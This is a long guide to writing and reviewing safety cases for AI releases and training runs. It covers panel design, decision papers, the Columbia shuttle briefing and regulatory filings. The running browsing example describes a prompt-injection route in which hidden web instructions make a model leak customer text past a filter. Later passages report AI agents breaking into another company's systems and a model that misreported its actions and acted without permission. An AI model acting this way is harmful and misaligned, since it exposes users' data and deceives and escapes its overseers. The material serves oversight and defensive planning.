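The NeurIPS committees worked separately, so the experiments cannot show whether they would have corrected each other by talking. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested this by asking groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, the other two had four each, and each of the three had four bad points. When every student read all the information about the candidates, 83% of the 18 groups chose A.

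In 38 other groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones. No two students in a group had the same two, and each group had all eight between them. The students knew that their information might differ. Only 18% of these groups chose A, and all seven that did happened to start with at least two members who preferred A. After the discussion, students in these groups remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had read those points beforehand.

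Psychologists call this arrangement of facts a hidden profile, and later research has confirmed that groups handle it badly. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. It found that groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew, with a correlation of 0.56, according to Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites the same analysis as finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. An earlier meta-analysis of 4,795 groups, which Jarrett (2009) summarised, found that groups spend most of their time discussing what all their members already know.

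Lack of motivation doesn't seem to explain this. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups had money at stake and agreed on what they wanted from the choice, but still usually picked the worse option. AI reviewers may not help much either. *HiddenBench* (2025) reports that, across 15 language models, groups of AI agents solved 30.1% of hidden-profile tasks, while single agents with all the information solved 80.7%. Larger groups did worse than smaller ones.

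Members of a safety panel have advantages over the students. They are usually professionals with a written file and weeks to read it, and they can ask for more information. The experimenters also arranged the facts so that the ones everyone knew pointed to the wrong answer, which will be true of only some real cases. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often safety panels fail.

The underlying problem is still likely to affect them, because dividing a safety case by expertise means that each reviewer knows different facts. Suppose three people review the browsing feature from the earlier example. The security engineer knows that the outgoing filter skips any web address on a customer's approved list. The specialist in customer settings knows that several customers have put a public file-sharing site on their lists. The red-teamer knows that hidden instructions can make the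 model upload text to such a site. None of these facts would alarm the person who knows it, but together they mean that the model could leak those customers' text to the site without the filter stopping it.

The wording of the panel's task may affect how much the panel overlooks. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* proposes that groups may overlook less when they believe their question has a demonstrably correct answer. "Is there any way for a page of pasted text to leave the system?" is closer to that kind of question than "Is the feature safe enough?"

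### Dividing the document

The most reliable remedy in these experiments is to let everyone see the important facts. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. All 19 groups whose members had the full information chose the best candidate, compared with 35% of the 116 groups whose members each had only part of it.

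The writer can't expect every panel member to study several hundred pages, so the first few pages should be written for all of them to read. These pages should contain the top claim, the scope, a diagram of the argument, the open defeaters, the list of anything the developer removed, and any other fact that could change the conclusion. They should also list the panel members, with what each one knows and will read. Nicholson and colleagues identify knowing who knows what as one of the few measures that have improved both information sharing and the decision.

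The rest can be modules, each of which a specialist can check without reading the others. A module should begin with what it takes for granted from elsewhere and end with what the other modules may rely on. For the browsing feature, they might look like this:

| Module | Reader | Takes for granted | Other modules may rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored files | Security engineer | Version 4.2, with memory off | The model cannot open stored files while browsing (C1.1) |
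| Outgoing filter | Red-teamer | Customers keep the default settings | The filter stops attempts to send out pasted text (C1.2) |
| Customer settings | Specialist in customer accounts | The filter checks every outgoing request | Several customers have put a file-sharing site on their approved list |

A person reading only the last two columns can see that the second and third modules contradict each other. Finding such contradictions is the job of the link reader, a named person who reads the opening pages and the start and end of every module. The link reader checks that the modules cover the same version and dates, that terms keep their meaning, that some module supports each assumption, and that the subclaims together are enough to establish the top claim. The link reader shouldn't be the writer, who already believes the parts fit.

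The link reader needs time set aside for this and the right to send a module back. In the calculation above, a link reader as reliable as the other reviewers would reduce the panel's misses from 52% to 40%. Adding a second reader for every module and for the links would then reduce them to 28%.

### Written findings before discussion

Panel members should write down their findings before they meet, so that the first speaker doesn't determine what everyone else discusses. When they meet, they should share those findings before their verdicts. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40% of groups solved a hidden profile when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they exchanged preferences first.

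Forming a verdict early may do harm even if the reviewer keeps it private. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information, then a record of a discussion that contained the full information. The participants still hardly ever found the best option, apparently because they judged the new facts by the preference they had already formed.

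A panel could therefore work in this order:

1. Each member writes a list of findings on their own, with the label of the claim each one affects, and adds anything relevant they know that isn't in the document. They make no recommendation yet.
2. A coordinator sends all the lists out together. The panel starts with the items that only one person listed.
3. Each member writes a verdict and the reasons for it before hearing anyone else's.
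4. The panel discusses the differences. Anyone who changes their verdict records which fact or argument persuaded them.

The separate lists also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws the panel has missed. Suppose one reviewer finds ten flaws, another finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's ten, or 40%. If the second reviewer also found about 40% of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. The two have found 14, so they have missed about six. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to notice the same obvious flaws, and it leaves out any flaws that neither could detect from the document.

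Before step 3, the panel might also imagine that the decision has already gone badly wrong and list possible reasons. Nicholson and colleagues tested this kind of exercise with groups making a hiring decision and found that it improved both information sharing and the choice. For the browsing feature, the panel could suppose that a customer's contract appeared online in March and try to explain how it got there.

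### Recording dissent

The groups that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied chose the best candidate more often when their members disagreed at first, even if nobody started with the right answer. When information was divided and all three members first preferred the same wrong candidate, 7% of groups chose the best one. When they disagreed but were all wrong, 26% did, and when one of them was right, 62% did. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed. In one group that agreed, the members shared their preferences and chose the candidate without mentioning any facts.

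A developer would do better to choose reviewers who already have different views of the system than to appoint someone to disagree. In studies that Nicholson and colleagues review, making each group member argue for a different candidate brought out more facts but didn't improve the decision. Appointing a devil's advocate did improve decisions, but caused more personal friction.

The panel's report should record its members' differences. If the panel edits its conclusion until everyone can sign it, the decision-maker may never learn that the security specialist had doubts about the filter. The decision-maker would learn little more from a vote count. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each has more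 evidence of guilt than of innocence, so all three would vote "guilty", although their combined facts are three to two for "not guilty".

A useful record of dissent gives the claim in dispute, the reasons on each side and the evidence that would settle it. For the browsing feature, it might read:

> **C1.2, the outgoing filter.** Two reviewers accept this claim because few customers have changed the default settings, though neither has seen a count. The third, a security engineer, rejects it because none of the 500 test pages tried to upload text to a file-sharing site. She would accept it if the filter stopped 100 such attempts, a test that would take three days.

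The executive can now ask for the count, order the test or limit the release to customers with the default settings. The record should give the dissenter's field, even if it leaves out the name, because a security engineer's objection to the filter deserves more weight than her objection to a contract.

A panel that treats every objection as a veto will reject some sound safety cases. If each of three independent reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of sound cases, the panel will reject 27% of them. In 2021, two NeurIPS committees disagreed about whether the flaws in two papers were fatal, and the organisers accepted both papers on conditions that the committees set together. A safety panel can do the same if the developer can meet the conditions before release. Otherwise, the decision-maker has to choose with the objection unresolved.

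### When one accountable reviewer is better

People often work less hard in a group. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* notes that this happens when members share responsibility for a failure and no individual can be singled out. A report signed by six reviewers can create the same conditions, and each reviewer may assume that another has read the appendix.

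One named reviewer is usually better when the question belongs to a single field, such as whether engineers repeated a test on the right version. One reviewer is also usually better for a small change to a case they already know, or for an incident that needs an answer within the hour. Extra reviewers add little when visible flaws are easy to spot. If each reviewer in the calculation above missed only 5% of the visible flaws, one reviewer would miss 28.8% of all flaws and three would miss 25.0%.

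Before drafting for a single reviewer, the writer should ask the reviewer which parts they don't feel able to judge. The writer can explain some of these more fully and get a signed opinion from a specialist on others. If neither is possible for a part, the report should say that nobody with the relevant expertise has checked it. The writer should also add the reviewer's questions and the answers to the document. Otherwise the reviewer may approve an argument that was complete only in conversation, and the next reader will have only the incomplete written version.

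For a major release, a developer can combine the two arrangements. One lead reviewer reads the whole document, acts as link reader and signs the review. A specialist takes responsibility for each module. The lead reviewer may overrule a specialist, but must explain why in writing and include the specialist's objection in the report.

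## Briefing executives and boards

The person who decides on a major release may have half an hour for the review. A shortened safety case may not help them, because it is still written to show a reviewer whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, a white paper proposing large trials of AI systems in everyday use, argue that leaders usually have enough technical detail but can't tell what it means for the people and work they are responsible for. A manager told of an "11% hallucination rate" still needs to know 11% of what, for whom, and under which conditions. A writer can supply much of that context without new trials by building the briefing around the decision the reader has to make.

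### The decision paper

The paper should be one or two pages of prose, with labels that lead back to the full safety case. It needs seven items, in this order:

1. The decision requested, with its date, the options and what happens if nobody decides. Executives who meet the evidence first have to guess what it is for.
2. The recommendation, and who is making it. The executive can then test everything that follows against it. This has a drawback, since people tend to judge new facts by a preference they have already formed, so the next three items all give reasons for doubt.
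3. The residual risk and who bears it. The people who gain from a launch are often not the ones it could harm, and whoever signs is accepting the risk on behalf of others.
4. The weakest step in the argument, and what follows if it fails. An executive can't check 50 claims but can ask hard questions about one, or order a precaution in case it is wrong.
5. The reviewers' dissent, in their own words. A writer who paraphrases an objection to their own recommendation will probably soften it.
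6. The alternatives with their costs, including the cost of the recommended option. If the paper omits the costs, a cheap precaution may look expensive.
7. What would reverse the recommendation. This should be something people can observe, so that everyone knows when the approval no longer applies.

For the browsing feature from the earlier example, with invented costs, the paper might read:

> **Decision.** We need you to choose by 14 December whether 300 business customers get version 4.2 with web browsing, get it without browsing, or wait. If nobody decides, we will not launch. **Recommendation.** The head of product safety recommends launching without browsing and deciding on browsing after 9 January. **Residual risk.** With browsing off, a web page should have no way to make the model send out a customer's text. If the switch failed, the customer and anyone named in its documents would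 bear the harm. **Weakest step.** We assume that the switch blocks every outgoing request. Engineers have checked this on 20 test accounts but not on any customer's account. **Dissent.** Two of the three reviewers would allow browsing now for customers who keep the default settings: "A gradual leak would take hundreds of requests, and staff would notice." The third disagrees: "Nobody has tested whether they would." **Alternatives.** Launching with browsing would avoid any delay but expose customers to a kind of leak we have not tested for. Blocking pasted documents during browsing would take two weeks to build and need a new safety argument. Waiting until 9 January would cost about $400,000 in sales. The recommended option would cost about $90,000, because some customers want browsing. **What would change our recommendation.** We would support browsing if the filter stopped every gradual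 leak in the January tests and 100 attempts to upload text to a file-sharing site. We would stop the launch if any account with browsing off sent an outgoing request.

The paper leaves out the log of 2,000 refused attempts to open a customer's files because the log, though good evidence, wouldn't affect the choice between these options. The writer can test every other fact by asking whether the executive might decide differently without it.

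### How a board committee's paper differs

The executive decides whether to launch, while a board committee that oversees the executive, such as the one in the White House Accord, decides whether management is handling the risk properly. The same seven items work for both readers, but the contents of each item depend on which decision the reader is making.

| Item | Executive's paper | Board committee's paper |
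|---|---|---|
| Decision requested | Approve, restrict, delay or stop | Accept management's handling, require a change, or delay the release if the committee has that power |
| Recommendation | What the safety team advises | What the executive decided, and any advice the executive rejected |
| Residual risk | The risk from this release | The risk from this release and the company's other systems together, against the limit the board set |
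| Weakest step | What to check or control before signing | When management learned of it, and who is dealing with it |
| Dissent | The reviewers' objections | The same objections in the same words, with the executive's reply |
| Alternatives | The cost of each option | Why the executive rejected any safer option |
| Reversal | What should make the executive stop | What management must report to the committee, and how soon |

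The committee also needs to know what happened to earlier conditions. In February, its members should be able to see whether the browsing tests finished on 9 January and whether anyone turned browsing on before then.

An executive who writes the committee's paper is reporting on their own performance, so the committee should receive the original decision paper, unedited, as an attachment, and the reviewers should be able to speak to the committee without the executive present. However, directors who have the whole file may start to remake the executive's decision with less knowledge of the system, and then nobody is clearly responsible for it. This is less likely if the committee's paper begins by stating what the committee has to decide.

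### The Columbia briefing

On 16 January 2003, about 80 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers briefed managers on the possible damage, and one of their slides later became a famous example of bad technical communication. The shuttle broke apart on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces the slide and reconstructs the events around it day by day.

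Analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, worked through the weekend after the launch. Their estimates of the foam's size and its speed, about 511 miles per hour, later proved accurate. To predict the damage, they used Crater, a mathematical model of how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-shield tiles. Engineers had tested Crater only on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The analysts thought the foam might be 640 times larger than that, and investigators later put the figure at 400.

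Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles, which suggested that hot gas could burn through the wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and didn't account for the tiles' stronger bottom layer. But the tests couldn't show whether Crater would also overestimate the damage from a piece hundreds of times larger. The engineers knew about the difference in size, but the investigators thought they didn't fully understand how it affected the prediction. The engineers also didn't know exactly where the foam had hit, and they wanted photographs of the wing.

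The slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A manager could easily take "conservatism" to mean that the shuttle had a margin of safety. In an analysis that the investigators published, Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information, pointed out that the word referred to the choice of test models, not to the predicted damage.

Below the title, the engineers had arranged 11 simple sentences in a hierarchy of six levels. The first finding was that Crater had overpredicted the penetration of the tiles' coating. The difference in size appeared only in the last line, as "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test". (The ramp was the part of the tank's foam that had come off.) A reader had to divide one number by the other to learn that the foam was 640 times larger than anything in the tests. Tufte suggested the title "Review of Test Data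 Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

The engineers presented their slides on 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed the team evaluating problems during the mission. So many colleagues came that some stood in the hallway. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that the engineers stressed the uncertainties but concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. Some attendees thought management heard only the conclusion.

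An hour later, McCormack summarised the 40-minute briefing for senior managers in about three minutes, without the slides. He told them there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size and where it had hit. He called Crater the engineers' "official evaluation tool" but did not mention that the engineers were using it far outside its tested range. The chair, Linda Ham, concluded that the shuttle would not burn through and that the damage would only mean repairs after landing. Nobody asked a technical question, and the foam was left out of the official minutes.

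Using only what they knew at the time, the engineers could have written:

> We ask you to have the military photograph the left wing today. Our model predicts damage deeper than the tiles. We think it overestimates the damage, but nobody has tested it on pieces larger than 3 cubic inches, and the piece that hit the wing may be 640 times larger. If we are wrong, the crew could die on re-entry. Turning the shuttle for the photographs would interrupt some experiments.

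### Why the slide was only part of the problem

A better slide might not have saved the crew. The managers at the 8 a.m. meeting were listening to McCormack, though the slides also circulated by email. Some managers had formed their view a week earlier, on 17 January, when they said the strike posed no safety issue. No one had begun to analyse it yet. On 22 January, two days before the briefing, Ham ended an attempt to get photographs from the military about 90 minutes after it began. She had asked several managers whether they needed the photographs, but not the engineers who were analysing the strike.

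The engineers had also stopped asking for photographs of the wing. They had learned that management would consider only a "mandatory" need, which they couldn't prove without seeing the wing. The day before the briefing, they discussed adding a slide requesting the photographs and decided against it. The investigators concluded that NASA had inverted the burden of proof by expecting the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger instead of requiring proof that it was safe.

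The slide was about tiles, but the investigators traced the accident to a hole in the wing's leading edge, which was made of panels of a different material. The engineers had extrapolated from tests with ice to judge that the foam would not break those panels. Some of them were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, and nobody fully explained its assumptions to the managers. Even a perfectly clear slide about the tiles would have omitted this weakness in the analysis of the panels.

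A decision paper would have addressed some of these failures. It would have had to make a request, which the briefing did not. Its section on alternatives would have exposed another gap, because the investigators found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out how good the photographs would be or what they would cost. Ham reportedly thought that NASA could do nothing about any damage it found, and the paper could have made her defend that assumption. But a paper would have been just as easy to ignore as a slide for managers who had already made up their minds.

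The investigators still criticised NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical reports. According to Tufte, a second review group reached the same view in 2005. A decision paper is also short, so it needs to be backed by a full technical report that the executive can ask to see.

### A one-page card compared with a full report

Experimental evidence on short documents is more encouraging. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) introduces a one-page summary of an AI system's uses, data, benefits, risks and safeguards, and compares it with a full impact assessment report. The participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public, all living in the United States.

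Each participant wrote two emails of 50 to 250 words, one using the card and one using the report. The emails were about two imaginary supermarket systems, a checkout that recognised customers' faces and a camera that read number plates in the car park. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee for or against a system. Members of the public wrote to thank the company using the system or to ask the company to remove it.

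Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the participant had used. All three groups wrote better emails with the card and finished sooner.

| Group | Average quality, report | Average quality, card | Average time, report | Average time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
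| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The experts benefited at least as much as the public did, so technical directors may also want a short paper. However, the scores measured how well participants justified a recommendation, not whether it was right. A participant could score highly with a clear, specific and well-argued email in favour of a system that ought to be stopped. The researchers also did not test executives or directors, though they say they hope to include organisational leaders in future.

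The report was also mostly a wordier version of the card, so participants who used the card missed little. An executive who reads two pages instead of a 300-page safety case misses almost all of its content. The experiment supports using a clear layout, but it can't show that a writer has left out the right facts. One developer who used the card worried that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues do not think cards can replace detailed reports, particularly when a company must prove it complies with a rule.

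They also cite a 2023 study by Bracamonte and colleagues that compared short and long versions of a card describing an AI model. Participants, who had no AI expertise, found the short version easier to understand but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it. Directors need to judge the system correctly, which in some cases means trusting it less, so someone writing for a board shouldn't add pages just to raise trust.

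### Deciding whether training may continue

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.) Leaders would then need decision papers far more often than for major model launches, which may happen only a few times a year. Buhl and colleagues had already included training among the activities a safety case could cover, but OpenAI's guidelines give more detail on who would decide.

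A Chinese news report by 卜 (Bu), *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. The safety case covers how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report on the case's weaknesses, with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. The senior leaders who review the case include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

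Leaders would have to decide whether to start a run, whether to let it continue, whether a newly discovered flaw undermines the safety case, and whether to resume after a pause. How often they decide would depend on how long each approval lasts. A company with three simultaneous ten-week runs that reviews each one at the start and then every two weeks until it ends would make 15 decisions in ten weeks, not counting any pauses.

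Nobody will read 15 full papers with equal care, so most of them should be one-page updates. An update that lists only what has changed since the last approval can hide a slow drift, as happened with the space shuttle. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and managers cleared later launches partly by repeating previous assessments. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that people can start treating a problem as harmless when they hear the same conclusion often enough. So each update should also compare the run with the conditions of its first approval, and the approval should lapse on a fixed date unless the leaders renew it.

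Some decisions must be made too quickly for anyone to write a decision paper. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Leaders therefore need to decide in advance what should stop a run and who has the authority to stop it. They can take more time to decide whether to restart it, and that decision should require a full paper.

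The paper should include options between continuing and stopping. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it did smaller runs to test its safeguards, and it moved safety research to more secure systems first. Help Net Security reports that these measures brought significant costs and delays to research, and monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

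The weakest step will probably change as a model moves from training to release. OpenAI said in November that it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. A training paper might therefore focus mostly on whether the model could reach the internet, and a launch paper on whether it does things its users haven't authorised.

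OpenAI faced the second problem in September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without permission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. Under OpenAI's proposal, that training would need another safety case, so leaders who refuse a launch may soon face another decision. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the proposal would be enough but thought full implementation would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

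Every reviewer Bu lists as having a veto is a company executive, and at least one, the head of research, has an obvious interest in seeing runs finish. OpenAI would hold the senior leader of each run accountable for its safety case and open the cases to oversight bodies such as the board's safety committee. The committee can't study every case, but it can ask for a quarterly list of approvals, vetoes, pauses and dissent reports that the reviewers overruled. It should also read one or two complete cases and choose them itself, because executives would be tempted to offer the ones that went well.

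## Filing with regulators and informing legislators

A board can ask management anything about a model, while a regulator usually works from questions already set by law. A legislator can change those questions, but may have only a few minutes to read one page on why they need changing. The safety case supplies the evidence for both the regulator and the legislator, but neither can use it as it stands.

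### What changes when the law requires the document

Which risks belong in a filing depends on the law. A leak of one customer's text, the danger in the browsing example, probably wouldn't belong in a filing under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, defined as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Sending the whole safety case would make the pages California requires harder to find. The leak still matters under data protection law, which has its own regulator and forms.

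False statements also carry penalties. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of a general-purpose model for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

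Suppose a draft filing contains the sentence "Our monitoring prevents the model from helping anyone make a biological weapon." Nobody could know that this is true, because it is a promise about every future user. The writer could instead report what the company found (the figures are invented): "Between 3 and 14 November, our monitor blocked 940 of 1,000 test requests for help with a biological weapon. All the requests were in English." This version is safer to sign and gives the regulator more information. A cautious lawyer might prefer "We take appropriate measures to prevent misuse", which nobody could prove false, but it gives the regulator nothing to check.

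If something goes wrong, the regulator may also reread the filing alongside the company's logs and emails. A company that removes a reviewer's objection from its records for fear of this would be less protected than it might hope. The objection would probably survive in somebody's messages, and the company can use the good-faith exception more easily if it can show what it knew and why it disagreed.

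The writer should keep a register that lists, for each factual sentence in the filing, the supporting evidence, the date on which the sentence was true and the name of the person who confirmed it. Those people should reread their sentences on the day of filing, because an engineer may by then have changed a monitor that the filing describes.

### Following rules or arguing for an outcome

Regulators can put two quite different questions to a developer. One is whether the developer followed a specific rule, such as running a named test and keeping harmful answers below 2%. The other is whether the developer has made the risk low enough, by whatever means it chose. A test report may answer the first question completely, but only an argument can answer the second. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches on nine points:

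| | Specific rules | Arguing for an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Can go out of date and are slow to change | The developer picks methods that suit the system |
| Innovation | Little reason to do more than the rule requires | Room for better methods, which the regulator must then learn to review |
| Responsibility | The regulator must work out what is adequate, with less information | The developer must work it out |
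| Outside scrutiny | Easier, because rules are usually public, clear and fairly short | Harder, because a case may be long, technical and partly secret |
| Consistency | Everyone faces the same test | Much depends on the regulator's judgement |
| Cost to the developer | Often lower and more predictable, unless the rules require pointless work | Often higher, with less legal certainty |
| Gaming | Developers may find loopholes | A weak case may pass a subjective review |
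| Industry influence | Companies can lobby while officials write the rules | Officials have more room for favours, and may come to rely on companies for expertise |
| Cost to the regulator | Expensive to write and update, cheap to check | Possibly cheaper to set up, expensive to review |

Buhl and colleagues don't think either approach is better in general. Arguing for an outcome works best when experts can't yet say which precautions are enough, the danger is high, and the law covers a few companies that can afford the work. They think frontier AI probably meets most of these conditions. They are less certain about how high the danger is, on which experts disagree, and whether the number of companies will stay small.

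Developers know more about their systems than regulators do, which is one argument for making developers argue that their systems are safe. But the same gap makes it harder for a regulator to notice a bad argument, so it favours outcome arguments only if the regulator can get expert help. A sensible compromise is to set rules for facts that anyone can check, such as who ran a test and how soon a company reported an incident, and to require an argument for the judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

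A writer needs to know whether each part of a form is about a rule or an outcome. For a rule, the writer can put the requirement and the evidence side by side without an argument. "We followed our safety framework" doesn't answer a question about an outcome, for the same reason that it can't complete a safety case.

### The EU's model report

The EU's arrangement is close to that compromise. The AI Act places duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", and a code of practice describes one way of meeting them. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter call the code a voluntary tool (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*). Developers may show compliance by other suitable methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the duties are compulsory. Since 2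 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to a model or having it recalled. The Commission notes that the safety chapter concerns only a small number of developers.

A developer that signs up first adopts a safety framework and notifies the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The purpose of the framework, according to the *Safety and Security Chapter*, is to ensure that systemic risks are "acceptable". The developer then writes a model report for each model. In it, the developer has to:

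- explain why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins it allowed and the conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold
- describe how it decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- give its test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- attach any reports from outside evaluators, or explain why there are none

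The first item is effectively a safety case, so someone who has already written one can reuse its top claim, scope and open defeaters. The random examples are a simple way to guard against selective quotation. In one principle of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often have to use state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer that used a simple test should therefore explain in the filing why that test was enough, and a lack of time for a better one is not an adequate reason.

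The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if the developer sends an interim version first. Its staff may therefore finish reading after customers have started using the model. The model doesn't need a licence, so they can't withhold one. The writer can help them by opening with anything that would justify urgent action, such as a risk that no outsider has examined.

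### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 puts less weight on the argument and more on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. It doesn't have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, so a report that satisfies SB 53 could omit that justification, which is the most important section of an EU model report.

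New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar design but a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| Document | What it must contain | Who receives it, and when | Public or confidential | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model report | Why systemic risks are acceptable, with evidence | AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market | Confidential, with a public summary where assessing or reducing risk requires one | European Commission, which can demand changes, recall a model or impose fines |
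| California framework | How the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk | Anyone; the developer reviews it every year | Public, with some redactions | Attorney general, who can seek civil penalties |
| California transparency report | The model's uses and limits; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | Anyone, by the time of release | Public, with some redactions | Attorney general |
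| California summary on internal use | Catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Confidential | Attorney general |
| California incident report | What happened, when, and why it qualifies as a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Confidential | Attorney general |
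| New York framework and incident reports | How the developer manages severe risks, and any safety incidents | The public for the framework; the state for incidents, within 72 hours | The framework is public | Attorney general, who can seek civil penalties |

In California, emergency planners receive the confidential reports, but the attorney general's office is the one that can sue. The planners will want to know what could happen and whom to call, while the attorney general's lawyers will want to know whether a statement was true. The incident report should give the emergency information on its first page and keep the account of the company's compliance separate.

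The deadlines also affect the drafting. If a company establishes on 1 March 2027 that an incident has occurred, it must report to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. Few companies will understand an incident fully within three days, so the New York report should separate what the company has confirmed from what it suspects, and give the date of the next update. The company can then send California an updated version of the same account, which avoids the risk that an investigator reads two separately written accounts that contradict each other.

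Illinois has its own law, SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as similar to California's and inspired by it. Similar laws can still have different deadlines, recipients or definitions of an incident, so a company should check each statute rather than adapt its California forms from memory.

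Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma. Governments that act too early may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting may allow harm to happen first. California trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check. This should produce better evidence for later laws, but that will depend on decisions the state is still making, including which companies the law should cover, how much detail a framework must contain, and how officials should sort through incident reports. California also needs more people who can evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

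How much detail to include is probably the most important question for anyone writing a framework. A law that penalises companies for departing from their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to run four named tests before every release. California could reduce the problem by publishing the minimum that a framework must contain, such as the threshold, the test and the person who decides. Until it does, writers can name the tests and add a clause on when the company may replace one and how it will announce the change.

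Some of the people behind *Trust but Verify* have since moved to organisations with an interest in the subject. One writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings, another works for Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. These moves don't make the paper's list of problems wrong, and the writer at the Office of Emergency Services may help to solve some of them.

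### How a nuclear regulator reads a case

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and its predecessors have reviewed safety cases for decades. Under its *Safety Assessment Principles*, the guidance its inspectors use, a safety case should be accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its purpose. The operator should describe the plant's strengths, but also point out where its analysis is optimistic or uncertain and explain how much that matters. The people directly responsible for safety should own the case, so an operator that buys its case from a consultant and can't explain it falls short of the principles.

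Inspectors check a sample of the filing rather than every page, concentrating on the largest hazards and on anything new. They trace a claim through the argument to the calculation or test that supports it, and look further if they find a weakness. Making every claim traceable to its evidence therefore helps much more than adding pages.

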